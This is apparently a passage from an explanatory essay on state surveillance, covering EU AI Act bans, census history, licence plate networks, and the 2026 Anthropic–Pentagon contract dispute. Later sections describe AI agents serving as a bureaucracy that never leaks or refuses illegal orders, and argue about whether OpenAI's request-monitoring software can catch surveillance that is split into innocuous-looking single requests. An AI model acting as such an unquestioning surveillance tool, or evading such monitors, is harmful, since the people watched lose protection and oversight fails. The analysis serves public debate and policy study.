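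Legislators could close the gap without waiting for another court case. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana passed a law restricting such purchases by its own state and local agencies.

### Europe's bans

The European Union's AI Act forbids some uses of AI outright. Its original list of bans has applied since 2 February 2025, and several of them concern what a state can learn about people:

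| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on their behaviour or traits, if they then suffer in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did | Assessing people for a specific lawful purpose, such as checking a benefit claim against relevant records |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Identifying people as they pass | Looking for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
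| Sorting people by their bodies | Inferring race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering biometric data that an office obtained lawfully |
| Face databases | Building them by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Databases from other sources, such as police photographs |

Police can use the exceptions for live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and they need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start before applying, but must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. The American surveillance reforms had no comparable general rule for deleting what the government had already gathered.

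The bans also leave large gaps. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. It allows police to run facial recognition on recordings, under rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, while leaving the bans on social scoring and live facial recognition in place. Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

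In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law against Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned gatherings. Critics said this violated the Act, but that depends partly on whether the police compare faces live or from recordings. In June, a crowd that organisers estimated at well over 100,000 marched through Budapest anyway. The police later said they would not penalise people for taking part, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

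### Why some limits held better

The cases differ most in how early the limit took effect and what happened to data that the state already had.

| Case | Delay | Role of an emergency | Who could enforce the limit | Data already held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Protection suspended for five years | Congress removed the protection for the war | The bureau itself, whose director wanted repeal | Other agencies received it, and its later fate is unclear |
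| German census | None, as the court acted before census day | None in 1983; the court later rejected a general terrorist threat as grounds for a dragnet | A constitutional court | None yet collected |
| Aadhaar | Eight years from first enrolment | The court struck down a clause on disclosure for national security | The Supreme Court | The state kept the main database |
| SyRI | Six years from its legal basis | None | An ordinary court, after civil society groups sued | Agencies kept their original records |
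| Phone records | Almost 14 years | Terrorism was the reason for the programme | A secret court that heard one side | The NSA closed the archive to analysts |
| Geofence warrants | About ten years from first use | An exception for urgent cases | The Supreme Court | Google moved its users' data onto their phones |

The National Data Center and the German census suggest that a limit works best before the data exist, when opponents have to defeat only a plan rather than a working system. But this is only two cases, and even if early limits succeeded just half the time, both would succeed by chance one time in four. Both plans were also for research or statistics, and a police force might have fought harder for its own system. All the cases come from countries where courts can rule against the government, so they don't show how well privacy laws work elsewhere.

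The evidence on enforcement is a little stronger, because the US census allows a comparison within one agency. Austin and Capt led the Census Bureau under the same statute less than two years apart. Austin used the statute to deny the FBI access to census records, while Capt tried to have it repealed. The war helped Capt succeed, but he began his campaign months before the United States entered it. A statute whose enforcement depends on an agency's director can therefore fail as soon as a president replaces that director.

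As a remedy, Okamura wanted Congress to move all identifiable census records into the custody of the federal courts, so that a president would need the cooperation of another branch of government to open them. This would have been a stronger protection than the one Capt removed, but it might not have kept the records closed in 1942, since the federal courts upheld the removal of Japanese Americans during the war.

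## Whether practical obstacles have held, and which AI removes

A statute kept the FBI out of US census returns during the 1930s, but most people who have escaped official attention did so because of practical obstacles. The police never read what they had collected, the file was in another town, or the clerk who should have sent it was slow. Nobody designed these obstacles as safeguards, so they can disappear without a vote or a court case.

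### More recordings than listeners

On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic suggesting that something would happen the next day, but it did not translate them until 12 September. Three years later, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had more than 120,000 hours of untranslated terrorism-related recordings. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 67 years to listen to them once.

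Backlogs like this one protected ordinary people by accident. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said on EconTalk (2026) that the same limit applied to the personal data agencies buy, which took so long to analyse that they did it only for high-value targets. The shortage of staff therefore limited how many people an agency could examine. It did little to protect anyone the agency had already singled out, and it didn't stop agencies from storing what they couldn't read.

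With AI, an agency no longer has to leave recordings, old or new, untranscribed because it has too few linguists. In 2023 OpenAI charged 36 cents per hour of audio for Whisper, its speech recognition software. At that price, transcribing the FBI's whole backlog would cost about $43,000. The software would make mistakes with rare dialects and miss coded language, and people would still have to deal with the results, as with the street cameras.

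### Local cameras, national search

A police department's licence plate readers used to cover only its own town. To follow a car across three states, a detective had to contact each department and persuade someone there to look. Flock Safety made this unnecessary by supplying thousands of departments with the same system. A department has to share its own cameras to search others across the country, so each one had a reason to share.

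In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said the woman's family was worried about her safety. Before officers could search other states' cameras directly, the officer would have had to explain the request to police in those states, and some might have refused.

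Many cities and counties are now dropping Flock's surveillance cameras. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 that had done so since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Some of those cameras may still have been running, because the sources for the group's *Flock Termination Tracker* include votes and announcements, and it counts suspensions as well as cancellations. Hughes (*Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, 2026) reports that some police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves because Flock ignored their requests to take them down.

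The 214 places equal less than 4 percent of the municipalities with Flock cameras. The network makes 20 billion readings a month, an average of 69 for each of the country's roughly 290 million vehicles. If the places that left had an average number of cameras, that figure would fall by two or three. Even if half of all the cameras disappeared, the average vehicle would still be read more than once a day. Exposure varies widely, since a city commuter may pass several cameras every morning and a farmer none, but a town that cancels alone mostly protects people who rarely drive elsewhere.

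The cancellations could still spread. Sam Biddle, a technology reporter, says in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that people across the political spectrum hate the cameras. If so, the campaign doesn't depend on which party controls a council, and whole regions could cancel together.

Flock joined the files through a common supplier and a sharing rule, and reading number plates takes only fairly old software. Newer AI lets police search for things other than plates. In *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, Bondank-Harmon (2026) imagines a woman driving to a protest in Chicago whose bumper sticker, "No human being is illegal", triggers an alert. Police need a particular car in mind to search for a plate, but searching for a slogan can give them a list of people they had never heard of. AI can also match records from suppliers with incompatible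 systems.

### Refusing to answer

The Dutch census of 1971 required every household to fill in forms for processing by computer. Protesters reminded people of how the German occupiers had used the population register. Only a small minority refused to fill in the forms, but officials expected many more refusals next time, and the government cancelled the census planned for 1981. The Netherlands has not held a traditional census since. The protests led the government to rely more heavily on the wartime register's successor, the municipal population registers, which it combines with other official files and sample surveys to produce census tables.

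West Germany moved in the same direction more slowly. A planned boycott and a constitutional ruling stopped its 1983 census. When the government held a revised count in 1987, hundreds of local groups called for another boycott. Officials fined people who refused, and most households answered. At the next census, in 2011, Germany took most of its data from registers and questioned only about a tenth of the population.

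In Britain, one man's refusal to show his identity card helped to end the cards. The government had issued them in 1939 for wartime security, conscription and rationing, then kept them after the war. In December 1950 a police constable, Harold Muckle, stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding and asked for his card. Willcock refused. He lost his appeal in *Willcock v Muckle* in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, said that using a wartime law this way tended to turn law-abiding people into lawbreakers. A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952.

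The judges had upheld Willcock's conviction, so ending the cards was the ministers' choice. They could do so easily because the war was over and rationing was winding down. They kept the underlying register, which the National Health Service used to keep track of patients. In all three countries, people stopped or changed a particular demand for information, but the state went on using its registers.

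These protests were possible because officials had to ask people for information. When someone returns a blank form, an official has to send somebody to the house, and a few hundred thousand blank forms can ruin a census. A plate reader records cars without asking the driver for anything, so a driver who objects can only take another road or leave the car at home. People can switch off their phones during a demonstration, but software can look for the gap this leaves. With facial recognition, Muckle could have identified Willcock without asking for the card he refused to show.

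People can still refuse as voters. A driver could not opt out of Flock's cameras alone, but towns were able to cancel their contracts because the company needed each council's agreement and money. Voters have less power over a national agency that buys its data from a private seller, since they may not know about the purchase and have no local vote on it.

### Officials who slow the work

On the evening of 27 March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance dressed as policemen talked their way into Amsterdam's population registry. They drugged the guards, piled cards on the floor and set off explosives. Sympathetic firefighters arrived slowly and used far more water than they needed. The attack destroyed about 15 percent of the cards. The Germans caught most of the group and shot twelve men that July.

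Losing the cards made it harder for police to check forged papers, which helped people in hiding. But trains had already been taking Jews from the Netherlands to the death camps for eight months, and an office in The Hague held duplicates of the identity card records. British aircraft bombed that office in April 1944, after the mass deportations had ended, and killed dozens of people, many of them staff. Destroying a file that has been copied takes more than one attack, and modern agencies can copy their data far more easily than the Dutch offices could.

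René Carmille, who ran Vichy France's statistical service, is much harder to judge. He set up a national system of personal numbers, which survives in the French social security number. In 1941 he offered his office's punched-card machines to the Vichy agency in charge of anti-Jewish policy. Seltzer and Anderson judge him harshly. Others, including the journalist Edwin Black, credit him with sabotage. They say he deliberately delayed the work on Jews, that his staff never punched the answers to a question about Jewish descent, and that he was secretly using the files to prepare a French army to fight the Germans. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau in January 1945.

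His arrest and work with the resistance are good evidence that he opposed the occupation, but they don't establish why the tables were late. An office short of staff and materials might also have left a column unpunched. Officials can often disguise sabotage as incompetence, which makes it hard for historians to tell the two apart. The delay had limited effect, because the police in Paris used their own card index to arrest Jews.

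AI reduces the number of people who can obstruct or leak. Suppose each person who works on an unlawful programme has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. With 500 staff, the programme has a less than 1 percent chance of staying secret. With ten, the chance is about 90 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they often don't. The Stasi kept most of its secrets with 91,000 employees, but it relied heavily on fear and careful selection of staff, and a programme with ten people needs much less of both.

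An OpenAI employee similarly argues in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that leaders who control how a government's AI agents are trained or prompted could have a bureaucracy that never leaks or disobeys an illegal order. Even well-behaved agents might not prevent abuse. If the tax authority gives each agent one person to audit, the agents may be unable to tell that the targets were all chosen for their politics, while a human auditor may notice from reading the news.

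Developers can also train models to refuse some orders. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems should have a robust sense of morality, and points to the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989. But each of those guards could make up his own mind, while every copy of a model has had the same training. A government that dislikes a model's refusals can also replace the model, so whether they stop the government depends largely on whether other suppliers will offer a more obedient one.

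### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers have refused before. After the September 2001 attacks, the phone company Qwest reportedly declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. Larger companies agreed, and the programme went ahead without Qwest's records.

In 2026 Anthropic tested how far a supplier can limit a government's use of a product it badly wants. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

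On surveillance, the talks reportedly failed over data the government can buy without a warrant. According to New York Times reporting quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence law. But it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial bulk data about Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wanted to allow that use. He later said losing access to public databases would have hurt military readiness.

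Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in a public refusal on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, the law has not caught up. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

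The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting illegal surveillance and that a contractor should not add its own rules to the law. It also worried about depending on Anthropic. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Patel thinks Anthropic's limits were right but accepts part of the Pentagon's reasoning. He compares Anthropic's position to Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite service if he decided that a war lacked congressional approval.

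That is a good reason not to sign a contract, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went much further. He had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for saboteurs, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

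### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" and originally ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. Transformer objected that almost any constraint would satisfy this wording. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data in bulk and didn't think it needed a warrant.

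On 2 March OpenAI announced new terms that prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use the models. As written, the terms cover much of what Anthropic had reportedly asked for, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

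The companies also planned to enforce their limits differently:

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic rule** | Specified uses banned, even if lawful | All lawful purposes, with named exceptions |
| **Purchased data on Americans** | Covered by the general ban on mass surveillance | Deliberate monitoring expressly banned |
| **Where the model runs** | On government or contractors' systems | In the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
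| **What the company can see** | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses it | Cleared OpenAI staff take part |

Anthropic's ban was stricter at first, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI's arrangement could detect more. The OpenAI employee argues that safety software can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect, because mass surveillance requires many requests. If the software detected only one surveillance request in 1,000, and the Pentagon made 10,000, the chance of missing them all would be less than one in 20,000. But this argument holds only if individual requests look suspicious. A request to summarise one person's movements may look the same whether the agency is investigating a spy or working through a list of millions.

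An alarm also helps only if OpenAI can act on it. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, asked which part of the contract would prevail if the safety software blocked a lawful use. The published terms don't specify this.

### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts have ruled differently on the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the one made under the older law. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide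 ban and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority answered the point about access by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and sabotage but not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's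 demands or be labelled a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so. Neither court has decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data on millions of Americans.

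### Whether a company should decide

Many people who dislike mass surveillance also dislike a company setting the limits on it. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* points out that Amodei is unelected and not accountable to the public, whereas voters elect the Congress that makes the laws. Michael, quoted in Lawfare, similarly objects to letting "any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress has passed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, criticises both sides for settling the rules by ad hoc haggling.

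The podcaster Robert Wiblin replies that people can judge both an outcome and the process that leads to it. Someone can believe that Congress should make the rules and still be glad that a company refused to help with something harmful. The Pentagon's position also gave Congress a smaller role than it might seem, because under an "all lawful uses" clause the executive usually decides what is lawful until a court stops it. In the case of the NSA's phone records, that took more than 13 years.

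The democratic argument is right that Congress should have the final say. If Congress expressly authorised this kind of surveillance, a company's objection should not be able to block it. But that doesn't mean every company has to sell its help in the meantime, because if one refuses, Congress can still act and the Pentagon can still buy from another. The democratic argument would be much stronger if only one company made a usable model, because its refusal would then work as a veto.

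OpenAI's agreement on the same day showed that Anthropic had no veto. Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the terms, since OpenAI added the language on purchased data only after three days of public criticism. Patel doubts that even a joint refusal by AI companies would remain an obstacle for long. Analyzing camera footage doesn't require the best model available, and he expects open models, which a government can run without the developer's permission, to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest.

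### Sorting the obstacles

AI removes one of the five obstacles, weakens three and leaves one standing for now:

| Obstacle | How well it held | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to read the data | Protected most people, but not chosen targets | Removes it |
| Separate files | Failed for number plates once departments shared a supplier | Weakens it by matching incompatible records |
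| Public refusal | Stopped some censuses and helped end identity cards, but the registers survived | Weakens it where officials can observe people without asking, but not where they need votes or money |
| Officials who obstruct | Delayed some persecution, at great personal risk | Weakens it in offices more than on the street |
| Suppliers who refuse | Affected the terms, but other suppliers took the work | Leaves it standing while the government needs a company's model |

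These obstacles were always connected. A government that had to hire thousands of people to read files also had to trust them, and any of them could work slowly, warn a neighbour or talk to a journalist. When AI reads the files, the government needs fewer of those people but depends more on the company that supplies the model. If the government switches to an open model it can run itself, it no longer needs that company's agreement either.
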